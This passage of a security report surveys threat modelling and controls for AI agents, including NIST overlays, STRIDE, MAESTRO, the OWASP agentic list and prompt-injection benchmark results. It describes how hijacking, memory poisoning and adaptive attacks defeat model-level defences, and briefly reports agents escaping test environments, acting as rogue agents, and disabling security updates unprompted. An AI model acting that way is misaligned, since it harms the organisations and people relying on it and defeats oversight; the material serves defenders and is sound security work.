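An overlay could close many of these gaps by specifying which controls every agency should add for an agent and how to interpret them. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, feedback from participants in a workshop on its Cyber AI Profile led NIST to plan implementation-focused guidelines and begin work on a set of AI overlays. On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper with use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

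The descriptions of the agent use cases are still thin. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* characterises single agents by their ability to make decisions, plan, adapt and carry out tasks with limited human supervision, and adds that multi-agent systems cooperate and coordinate their actions. This describes what is new about agents but doesn't help much in choosing controls. A simple agent that can issue payments needs many more controls than an excellent planner that can only read a public web page. NIST's later request for information would be a better starting point because it focuses on tools and lasting outside effects.

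Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, describe a four-step method for developing an overlay. Developers choose a use case, assess its cybersecurity risks, select and tailor controls to manage those risks, and compare the result with the controls an organisation already has. Pillitteri and Vassilev use the example of model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to change its behaviour, and give an open-ended list of eleven controls and enhancements that might help. All but system partitioning (SC-32) are already in the moderate baseline.

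That example supports the view that existing controls, at least as written, cover much of what AI systems need. It is weaker evidence about whether organisations apply them where they are needed. An agency may check the integrity of its operating system files every night and never check the model's weights. The comparison in the last step is meant to expose such gaps, since Pillitteri and Vassilev ask which AI-specific risks the existing controls fail to address.

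In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion at a workshop. The overlay's two uses are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. According to the outline, NIST plans to develop the overlays by starting from its published taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matching the attacks to controls, setting aside the controls an organisation should already have, and tailoring the rest.

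NIST assumes that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. It asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it. The assumption keeps the overlays short, but an agency that applied such an overlay to a low-impact agent on top of the low baseline would lack controls that the overlay relies on, including AC-4, AC-5 and SI-10. The agency would first have to bring the agent up to the moderate baseline, which may be sensible anyway.

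The outline works through eleven controls and enhancements as examples. Six of them, including threat modelling by developers and the prevention of data leaks, are outside the moderate baseline, which suggests that NIST is willing to use the parts of its catalogue that the baselines leave out. NIST also invited proposals for entirely new controls.

NIST's outline concerns predictive AI, but its draft text for AC-6 applies least privilege to people and to "non-human identities", including AI agents. NIST suggests unique, unshared identities for components such as training pipelines, and service accounts that can reach only specific data and computing resources. It also expects the permissions of anything acting on a person's behalf to change over the system's life. An agency could apply much of this to an agent now.

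Other parts of the outline would transfer less well. For an enhancement on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests examining input for system-level commands, much as defenders look for attacks on databases. This would catch few prompt injections, because an instruction hidden in an email can be an ordinary English sentence, without the fixed grammar that makes database commands recognisable. The method may also need to change for the agent volume, because a taxonomy of attacks has no obvious category for an agent that disables security updates with no attacker involved.

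### What NIST has published so far

NIST has not published an overlay for agents. On 2 December 2026, the only overlay text on the project page was the predictive AI outline.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the first drafts to April through June 2026. It planned to release the agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, last and to finish all the volumes in 2027, if resources allowed. The 2027 date looks optimistic, because the project page has no full draft of even the predictive volume.

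The only visible change since then came on 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), in line with the September executive order. The five use cases are the same.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile (*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, NIST IR 8596, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) is a broader companion to the overlays. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organises security around desired outcomes, to three areas: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend"), and resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart").

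An organisation could use the profile to decide what it wants to achieve and in what order, then look to an overlay for specific controls. The relevant area for the office assistant is "Secure". An agent that a security team uses to investigate alerts would fall under both "Secure" and "Defend".

Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles* dates the preliminary draft to 16 December 2025 and describes an initial public draft as the next stage. NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month, summarised by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. The profile still appears to be at the preliminary stage, so it can inform an agency's planning but is a poor basis for an audit.

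### How well the approach fits agents

The best argument for the federal approach is that someone can check whether an organisation has followed it. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that AI security guidance is often very high-level, and that organisations need guidelines they can assess consistently. SP 800-53 has a companion assessment guide, SP 800-53A. Under AC-6(7), for example, an agency must decide how often to review privileges, and an assessor can ask for the records, which gives an audit a firmer basis than general advice to grant agents as little access as possible.

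As with secure development guidance, the staff to apply these controls are already in place, and NIST notes that many organisations have processes for planning and assessing them. The baselines are also binding, but the overlays would be compulsory only if an agency or the Office of Management and Budget required them.

Assessors may concentrate on the controls that are easiest to audit. They can confirm that the office assistant has access to one mailbox, but they can't confirm in the same way that the model will ignore a hostile email. NIST acknowledges a related weakness in assessing controls one at a time, since security usually comes from several working together, and suggests grouping them into "capabilities". An agency might define one capability as keeping internal mail from reaching outsiders through the assistant, and then judge whether the access limits, flow rules, boundary protection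 and logs achieve this together. This would suit agents much better than passing or failing each control separately.

The common criticism that the controls suit systems with fixed functions better than they suit agents is only partly fair. NIST assumes that the systems under its baselines are general-purpose and networked, and treats limited functions, as in a printer, as a reason to tailor. An ordinary office computer can also do many things that nobody listed in advance. The criticism is stronger for AC-6 and CM-7, which depend on knowing what a task needs. An agency can give the agent a narrower task, but it then loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

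A stronger criticism is that authorisation happens at a single moment. An official approves a system based on evidence of how it works, but an agent may not keep working that way. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. If an agency rents an agent, the supplier might replace the model without the agency changing any settings. The agent's memory also grows with use.

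The baselines partly address this. At every level they require continuous monitoring and an analysis of how changes affect the system, and at moderate impact and above they also require formal change control. A diligent agency could treat a new model version as a change that needs fresh testing, and could contractually require the supplier to give notice. But the monitoring is mainly a check on whether the agency's controls are still in place. The agency would also have to watch what the agent does, and the baselines give little guidance on what counts as unusual behaviour in a system that rarely does the same thing twice.

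The delay in publishing the overlays is harder to excuse, though NIST has reasons to move carefully. It puts baseline changes through public review because organisations need stability, and a rushed overlay could lock in poor choices for years. But NIST can make smaller changes quickly. In August 2025, it added three controls and enhancements in a minor release of the catalogue, two on acquiring and developing systems and one on fixing flaws. None of the three is in the access control or identification families, where the baselines leave the largest gaps for agents.

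Despite the delay, an agent in a federal system needs a baseline and an authorisation today. Each agency has to do the tailoring alone for now, and two agencies with the same agent may reach quite different results. Until the agent volume appears, an agency could reasonably treat any agent that can act outside its own system as having at least moderate impact. It could then add the controls that aren't in any baseline, beginning with IA-9 for the agent's connections and AC-6(8) for requests from staff who hold fewer privileges than the agent. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that any community of interest can write an overlay, so agencies with similar agents could also publish one together without waiting for NIST.

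## Layered threat models and lists of agent-specific risks

An agency that tailors its own controls has to work out what could go wrong with its agent. Security researchers and industry groups have published methods and lists of risks that can help, and most of them argue that agents differ enough from ordinary software to need their own threat models.

### What STRIDE covers and where it struggles

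STRIDE is the older method that these publications most often criticise. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. An analyst draws the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, and marks the trust boundaries between them. The analyst then checks each part for six kinds of threat. For the office assistant, these might be:

- **Spoofing:** an outsider sends a request in the employee's name.
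- **Tampering:** someone alters the assistant's saved notes.
- **Repudiation:** an employee denies having asked for an action, and the logs can't settle the matter.
- **Information disclosure:** a confidential message reaches a supplier.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of mail stops the assistant from working.
- **Elevation of privilege:** someone gets the assistant to do what they aren't permitted to do themselves.

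*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) calls STRIDE a good starting point but finds that it does not adequately cover data poisoning, other attacks on machine learning, or agents that act unpredictably or interact with each other. Huang makes similar criticisms of five other methods, including PASTA, which ranks risks from the attacker's point of view, and LINDDUN, which deals with privacy.

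STRIDE's categories still describe the effects of many attacks on agents quite well. Poisoning an agent's memory is tampering, and a confused deputy is a form of elevation of privilege. Even *07 - Templates*, part of an online playbook for Huang's own method, has a field for each threat's STRIDE category. The categories work less well when there is no attacker. For example, an agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime has not impersonated anyone and may have stayed within its permissions.

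The security firm Bishop Fox makes a more precise criticism in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), which is that an agent has no fixed place in the diagram. It can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, and it may be trusted in one exchange and potentially hostile in another. Three features of agents cause much of this trouble:

- **Memory** lets text from one session influence another. The diagram can show that the assistant stores notes, but not that a note may later work as an instruction.
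- **Delegation** separates identity from authority. An analyst checking for spoofing asks whether an agent is genuine, but a genuine agent may be carrying out a stranger's request.
- **Open-ended tool choice** means that the analyst can't draw every data flow in advance. Information may pass from the mail search to the email sender on one request and not on the next.

Bishop Fox uses a flight-booking agent to show when STRIDE is enough and when it isn't. The simplest version only retrieves employee profiles and approved vendors from an internal database. An ordinary program doing the same job would face nearly the same threats, so STRIDE is enough. A later version can also call airlines' services and use the company's approval process. An airline could then move part of its price into fees, so that the agent buys an expensive flight that looks like the cheapest. None of STRIDE's categories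 fits this well, because the airline has only changed its own prices.

### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Huang's alternative is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025 and later adopted it officially. An analyst using MAESTRO divides the agent system into seven layers and looks for threats in each.

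| Layer | What it covers | Threats Huang names |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model at the agent's core | Inputs designed to fool the model, model theft, backdoors, poisoned training data, finding out whether particular data was used in training, repurposing the model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | Poisoned or altered data, data theft, reconstruction of training data or the model, compromised retrieval, denial of service |
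| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Compromised components, backdoors, hostile input, supply chain attacks, denial of service, agents that evade the framework's controls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or local systems that run the agent | Compromised software images, attacks on the software that manages them, altered set-up scripts, denial of service, hijacked computing power, movement from one system to another |
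| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Rigged evaluations, compromised monitoring tools, false monitoring data, leaks through logs, evasion of detection, denial of service |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including security agents | Poisoning, evasion, takeover or copying of security agents, bias, regulatory breaches, decisions nobody can explain |
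| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where agents meet users and each other | Malicious or impersonated agents, identity attacks, tool misuse, goal manipulation, manipulated registries, reviews and prices, faulty integrations, weaknesses in industry-specific agents, untraceable actions, inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do |

The table helps teams find threats outside the model. A team worried about prompt injection might otherwise forget that an attacker can also falsify the monitoring data. But the layers group threats of uneven importance. The seventh includes both tool misuse, a central problem for almost any agent, and fake marketplace reviews, which will be irrelevant to most office assistants.

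Prompt injection and agent memory do not appear in any layer's list. Huang mentions prompt injection only later, in a set of eight common agent designs, as the typical threat to a conversational agent without tight constraints. Users of the method have to decide which layer each belongs in. Bishop Fox puts prompt injection in layer 7 and memory poisoning in layer 2.

Huang adds five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, movement from one layer to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread between agents. In one example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). That data then corrupts the model (layer 1) at its next update.

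The procedure has six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers, and define each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions.
2. Go through the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that arise from interactions between layers.
4. Rate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and set priorities.
5. Plan mitigations. These may be specific to one layer, apply across layers or address AI in particular, such as training a model on hostile examples.
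6. Put the mitigations in place, monitor the system and update the threat model as it changes.

Most of these steps would be familiar from any risk assessment. The second step is the most specific to AI because it comes with about 50 threats to consider. Teams get much less help with the third, which has only five broad types of threat.

A small team may get more from the eight agent designs, since each comes with a typical threat and some mitigations. For example, Huang warns that when a higher-level agent controls others, an attacker who takes it over can manipulate the agents below it. The playbook's *00 - Overview* calls MAESTRO likely overkill for a simple call to a language model without tools, memory or autonomy.

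### What version 2.0 changes

On 22 June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which it has tagged as open for peer review. It expands the seven layers to ten, in three domains. The accompanying reference architecture, *AI Agents* (2026), groups them as follows:

- Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
- Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution.
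- Layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

In the 2025 version of MAESTRO, security and compliance shared one layer, and identity attacks were among the threats in layer 7. Version 2.0 has cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management, which together enforce a central "Trust Control Plane". This moves the framework closer to the view that something outside the model has to decide what an agent may do. The Cloud Security Alliance compares a compromised agent to an insider threat that works at machine speed.

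The new numbering will be a nuisance for organisations that have filed threats by layer. Infrastructure, for example, has moved from layer 4 to the first domain. The older version also remains in use; Huang was still working with seven layers in August 2026.

### The OWASP lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community best known for its list of the ten main security risks to web applications. In December 2025, it released a similar list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). This list is much quicker to use than MAESTRO because a team can start from ten named risks without drawing a diagram.

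The risk descriptions below follow *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario. This section pairs each risk with a defence in line with OWASP's general mitigations, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as operational constraints, strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight.

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.** Hidden instructions change what an agent is trying to do. In the EchoLeak case, they got an AI assistant to leak data silently. Operators should treat incoming text as untrusted and restrict what the agent can do after reading it.
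- **ASI02, Tool Misuse.** An agent uses a legitimate tool in a destructive way, as happened with Amazon Q. The main defence is to narrow what each tool can do and require confirmation for destructive actions.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse.** Leaked credentials let an agent act far outside its intended scope. Operators can give each agent its own identity, with credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards.
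- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities.** An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running, such as an outside tool. Operators can allow only components they have checked, and block unreviewed changes to them.
- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution.** Ordinary language leads an agent to run harmful code, as with AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. Any code an agent writes should run in a sandbox, away from credentials and important data.
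- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning.** False information in an agent's memory affects its behaviour long after the attacker has gone. Operators can check what the agent saves, record where it came from and delete it after a set time.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication.** Forged messages misdirect a group of agents. Each agent needs a way to verify who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.
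- **ASI08, Cascading Failures.** One false signal spreads through connected systems and does more damage at each stage. Limits on the number or value of actions can stop the chain early.
- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.** A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. The approval screen should show the action itself, such as the recipient and the amount, as well as the agent's account of it.
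- **ASI10, Rogue Agents.** An agent conceals what it is doing or acts on goals its operator didn't set. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident at Replit, a coding platform. Operators need monitoring and a way to stop the agent that the agent can't disable.

Summaries of the last entry, rogue agents, differ on what makes an agent rogue. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes these agents as "compromised or malicious", and Auth0, an identity company, also calls them compromised. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment and self-directed action, which don't require an attacker. A team that relied on the companies' summaries might look only for signs of a break-in.

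OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege and least functionality. For example, the office assistant could keep the same mailbox access and tools, but draft its message to the supplier for the employee to send. It would have less agency because it could no longer send the message on its own.

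The principle is sensible, particularly for agents whose permissions are hard to narrow further. It is difficult to audit, though, because autonomy has no standard unit, whereas an assessor can list an agent's permissions. Operators would have to turn the principle into checkable limits, such as how many steps an agent may take or how much it may spend before a person has to approve.

The list's main strength is the breadth of the review behind it. According to OWASP's press release (2025), more than 100 people contributed, and the expert review board included representatives from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP describes the guidance as data-driven, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are not theoretical. In their announcement, they name an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents,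 cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

A well-documented incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it happens or how much damage it usually does, so the choice and order of entries still depend on expert judgement. The entries also overlap. One hostile email to the office assistant could hijack its goal, poison its memory and make it misuse its email tool, and three organisations might each record that attack under a different entry. This would make it hard to improve the ranking later by counting incidents.

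OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on large language models, and its resource pages now include a 2026 edition, dated 3 August. The LLM list covered excessive agency, but the team behind the agentic list felt that agents needed to be covered in more depth. An organisation deploying an agent should use both lists, because the agent has the weaknesses of its model too.

### What MITRE and NIST record about attacks

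MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage and includes case studies. Analysts use MAESTRO to anticipate what might go wrong, while ATLAS is closer to a record of methods that attackers or researchers have already demonstrated.

The catalogue has grown quickly to cover agents. In October 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added techniques for finding credentials in an agent's configuration, discovering its tools, collecting data through them and sending data out through a tool call. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Several of these techniques involve learning about the agent before misusing it, so operators should protect an agent's configuration about as carefully as its passwords, even when it seems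 to contain only descriptions of tools.

In May 2026, MITRE (2026) reported that its Secure AI project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. One good access limit can block many techniques, so the smaller number of mitigations isn't necessarily a bad sign.

In a February investigation, MITRE (2026) used the catalogue to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint should disrupt several attacks, so identifying these techniques gives defenders a better basis for setting priorities than a general ranking does. But the results come from incidents involving one agent, and attackers may find other techniques once defenders block the usual ones.

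*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST added an index of attacks and mitigations to that edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026 (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, 2026). The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It is open for comment until 18 December.

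The draft focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them, which NIST (2026) says will allow "fine-grain referencing". NIST plans to build its delayed control overlays from its taxonomy, and the index could give the agent volume a much better starting point. Buyers could also cite the entries in contracts, and investigators could cite them in incident reports.

Some organisations have begun trying to combine the many existing frameworks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only "slices" of the risk, and proposes Cisco's own framework. The criticism is fair, but a new framework also gives security teams another set of terms to translate.

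The frameworks don't independently confirm one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Some of the same people worked on several of them. Apostol Vassilev leads NIST's taxonomy and sat on OWASP's review board. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco sat on the same board and co-wrote the 2025 taxonomy. Huang created MAESTRO and contributed to OWASP's lists. Such overlap is normal in a young field and probably makes the documents more consistent.

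### Failures between the layers

Layer-by-layer analysis can miss failures caused by interactions between layers. Huang makes this point in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026), about agents that left their test environments in July 2026 or earlier and broke into other organisations' systems. In Anthropic's case, the agent's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The combination was dangerous, but a reviewer checking only the instructions would have found a factual mistake, and one checking only the infrastructure would have found a routine fault.

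Huang also found that the incidents at both companies involved all seven layers but had almost opposite causes. Huang attributes Anthropic's mainly to faulty operations and OpenAI's to a model pursuing its goal too far. An investigator who only listed the affected layers would therefore have learned very little about what to fix. Huang distinguished the causes by comparing what had happened within and between the layers.

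Analysts may disagree about which layer a threat belongs to. Bishop Fox discusses a booking agent with too much access to approval records under layer 6, and later calls the same kind of problem a layer 4 issue. The playbook's templates allow one component to appear in several layers. The ambiguity does little harm if a single team finds and handles the threat. It could matter more in a large organisation that assigns each layer to a different team, because each team might assume that another was responsible.

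Interactions between parts are also the reason the May 2026 joint guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a commentary on the guidance, notes that it also points to STPA-Sec, which extends this MIT method to security. An STPA-Sec analysis of the office assistant would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a confidential message reaching a competitor.
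2. They draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. The employee instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the mail system, and the employee sees a short confirmation.
3. For each instruction, they ask when it would be harmful to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to let it continue too long.
4. They look for ways this could happen, including hostile input, missing feedback and a mistaken belief about the situation.

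The analysts might notice that the confirmation doesn't name the recipient, so the employee can't catch a misdirected message even if every component works as designed. Because the analysis starts from the loss, it also covers a harmful action whether an attacker caused it or the model took it unprompted.

STPA-Sec requires analysts to draw the control structure, but an agent that can pick new tools or create sub-agents may change that structure while it runs. The method also has no catalogue of attacks, so a team that has never heard of memory poisoning could easily overlook it. This is a good reason to consult the OWASP list or ATLAS during the fourth step.

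### How much testing there has been

There is little evidence that using any particular threat model reduces incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's work on agents. That is evidence that practitioners find it useful, but companies can adopt a framework because customers expect it, whether or not it improves their security.

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, came closer to a test. They built a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, used MAESTRO to identify ten threats to it, and tried out two of them. They first rated each threat as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) for likelihood *P*, impact *I* and exploitability *E*, which is how easily an attacker could carry it out. The risk score was the product of the three:

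*R = P × I × E*

Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, received the maximum score of 27. Manipulation of the agent's memory received 12.

These scores look more exact than they are. The researchers chose the ratings themselves, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only the order of low, medium and high, not how far apart they are. In one of their illustrations, a threat rated medium on all three measures scores 8, while a threat rated high, high and low scores 9 and gets a higher priority. If medium counted as 2.5 instead of 2, the first threat would score about 15.6 and the order would reverse.

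In the first trial, Zambare and colleagues replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic, and the agent's updates slowed. Their figures for the delay are inconsistent. In one passage they report that the normal interval of 7 to 8 seconds grew about 13-fold, and in another that it rose from 5 or 6 seconds to 13, a little more than double. In the second trial, they tampered with the historical log that served as the agent's memory. They concluded that both attacks measurably degraded performance and that MAESTRO is viable for mapping threats.

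The trials show that this prototype was vulnerable to two attacks, but not that using MAESTRO revealed anything an older method would have missed. An analyst using STRIDE, which Zambare and colleagues call inadequate for agents, would probably have listed both attacks, since denial of service and tampering are two of its six categories.

A more informative study would give several teams the same agent, with weaknesses known to the researchers, and assign each team a different method. The researchers could then compare how many weaknesses each team found, how serious they were and how long the work took. Without such results, teams can reasonably choose the method they find easiest to use. Bishop Fox advises teams to judge a threat model by whether it improves the system. A short analysis repeated after every new tool or model version may improve the system more than a ten-layer analysis completed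 once.

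## The case for enforcing security outside the model

Once a threat model shows that a hostile email might hijack an agent, the team has to decide where to stop the attack. It could rely on the model, training it to ignore instructions in emails or filtering what it reads. Or it could assume the model will sometimes obey instructions it should ignore, and have ordinary code around the model refuse harmful actions. Security engineers call the component that allows or refuses each request a policy decision point.

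People who want that component outside the model argue that a model can't be relied on to keep instructions and data apart, because it reads both in a single stream. On this view, the way to stop the office assistant from forwarding confidential mail is to remove its ability to do so, because it may not follow an instruction. Model developers accept part of the argument. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that security teams have to keep the agent's tasks within bounds.

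### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

Many security professionals compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a web form, and poorly written code passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

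In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, technical director David C calls comparing the two attacks dangerous. A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because it turns everything it receives into tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but the underlying technology does not distinguish data from instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

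He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority lies behind a request. With a language model, they can only make confusion less likely and less harmful. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

He therefore argues that developers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call, and limit the tools accordingly. He also recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the office assistant reads a supplier's email, it could then do only what the supplier may do, such as propose a new time.

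The argument shows that current models aren't guaranteed to resist hijacking, but not how often hijacking succeeds. If one attempt in a billion succeeded, few operators would need to redesign their deployments.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results of a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with AI developers and government AI institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened.

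Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called software tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to find this out. Even if attacks rarely succeed, an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day could fail regularly if enough of those messages were hostile.

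The competition also produced evidence that many models share the weakness. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Even so, the least robust model failed 17 times as often as the most robust. General capability explained little of the difference, so developers' training methods probably matter a great deal.

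Defences added to a model have often looked better in their designers' tests than they turned out to be. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, usually against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90% of the time:

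- **Prompting.** Two methods that help the model keep sight of the user's request let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones.
- **Training.** For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Filtering.** Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

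The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks used the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. None of the 12 defences used ordinary code to limit an agent's actions. The results are strong evidence against trusting models and filters, but they don't show that enforcing security outside the model works better. Five of the researchers also helped design CaMeL, an outside-enforcement system described below, so a replication by another group would be useful.

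*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences with an automated attacker that doesn't know which defence it faces and is told only whether each attack succeeded. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. Of the five defences that had stopped almost all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, held up against the adapted ones.

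Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. A defence can compare the agent's actions with a request like "Move Thursday's meeting to Tuesday", but it has almost nothing to compare them with if the request is "deal with the supplier's email". Vague requests are a problem for enforcement outside the model too, and people often use agents so that they don't have to spell out the details.

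### What developers reported in 2026

Hijacking rates in developers' own reports have fallen, but they depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests differ, so only the two GPT rows are directly comparable.

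| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | Not given | 27.0% after 15 |
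| GPT-6 Astra, same attacks | Not given | 8.5% after 15 |

The Claude rows show how much a single figure can hide. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

With *p* at 4.7%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, particularly after a hundred attempts, so Opus 4.5 probably resisted some attacks almost every time and others much less reliably. An attacker who finds an attack that it resists less reliably can keep using it.

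Astra's improvement is real, but the tests may overstate it. In OpenAI's internal tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures about 18-fold. Those tests used OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside OpenAI, but people had written them in earlier rounds against other models. Neither result measures how well Astra resists skilled people who adapt their attacks to it.

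Resistance to indirect injection can also vary within a model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower score for GPT-6 Sol than for Astra, which OpenAI released shortly before it. If the tests are comparable, GPT-6 Sol fails about 14 times as often. An operator that switched between the two models would change its exposure considerably without changing any permissions.

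The Claude figures in the table are out of date. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In November, Anthropic announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

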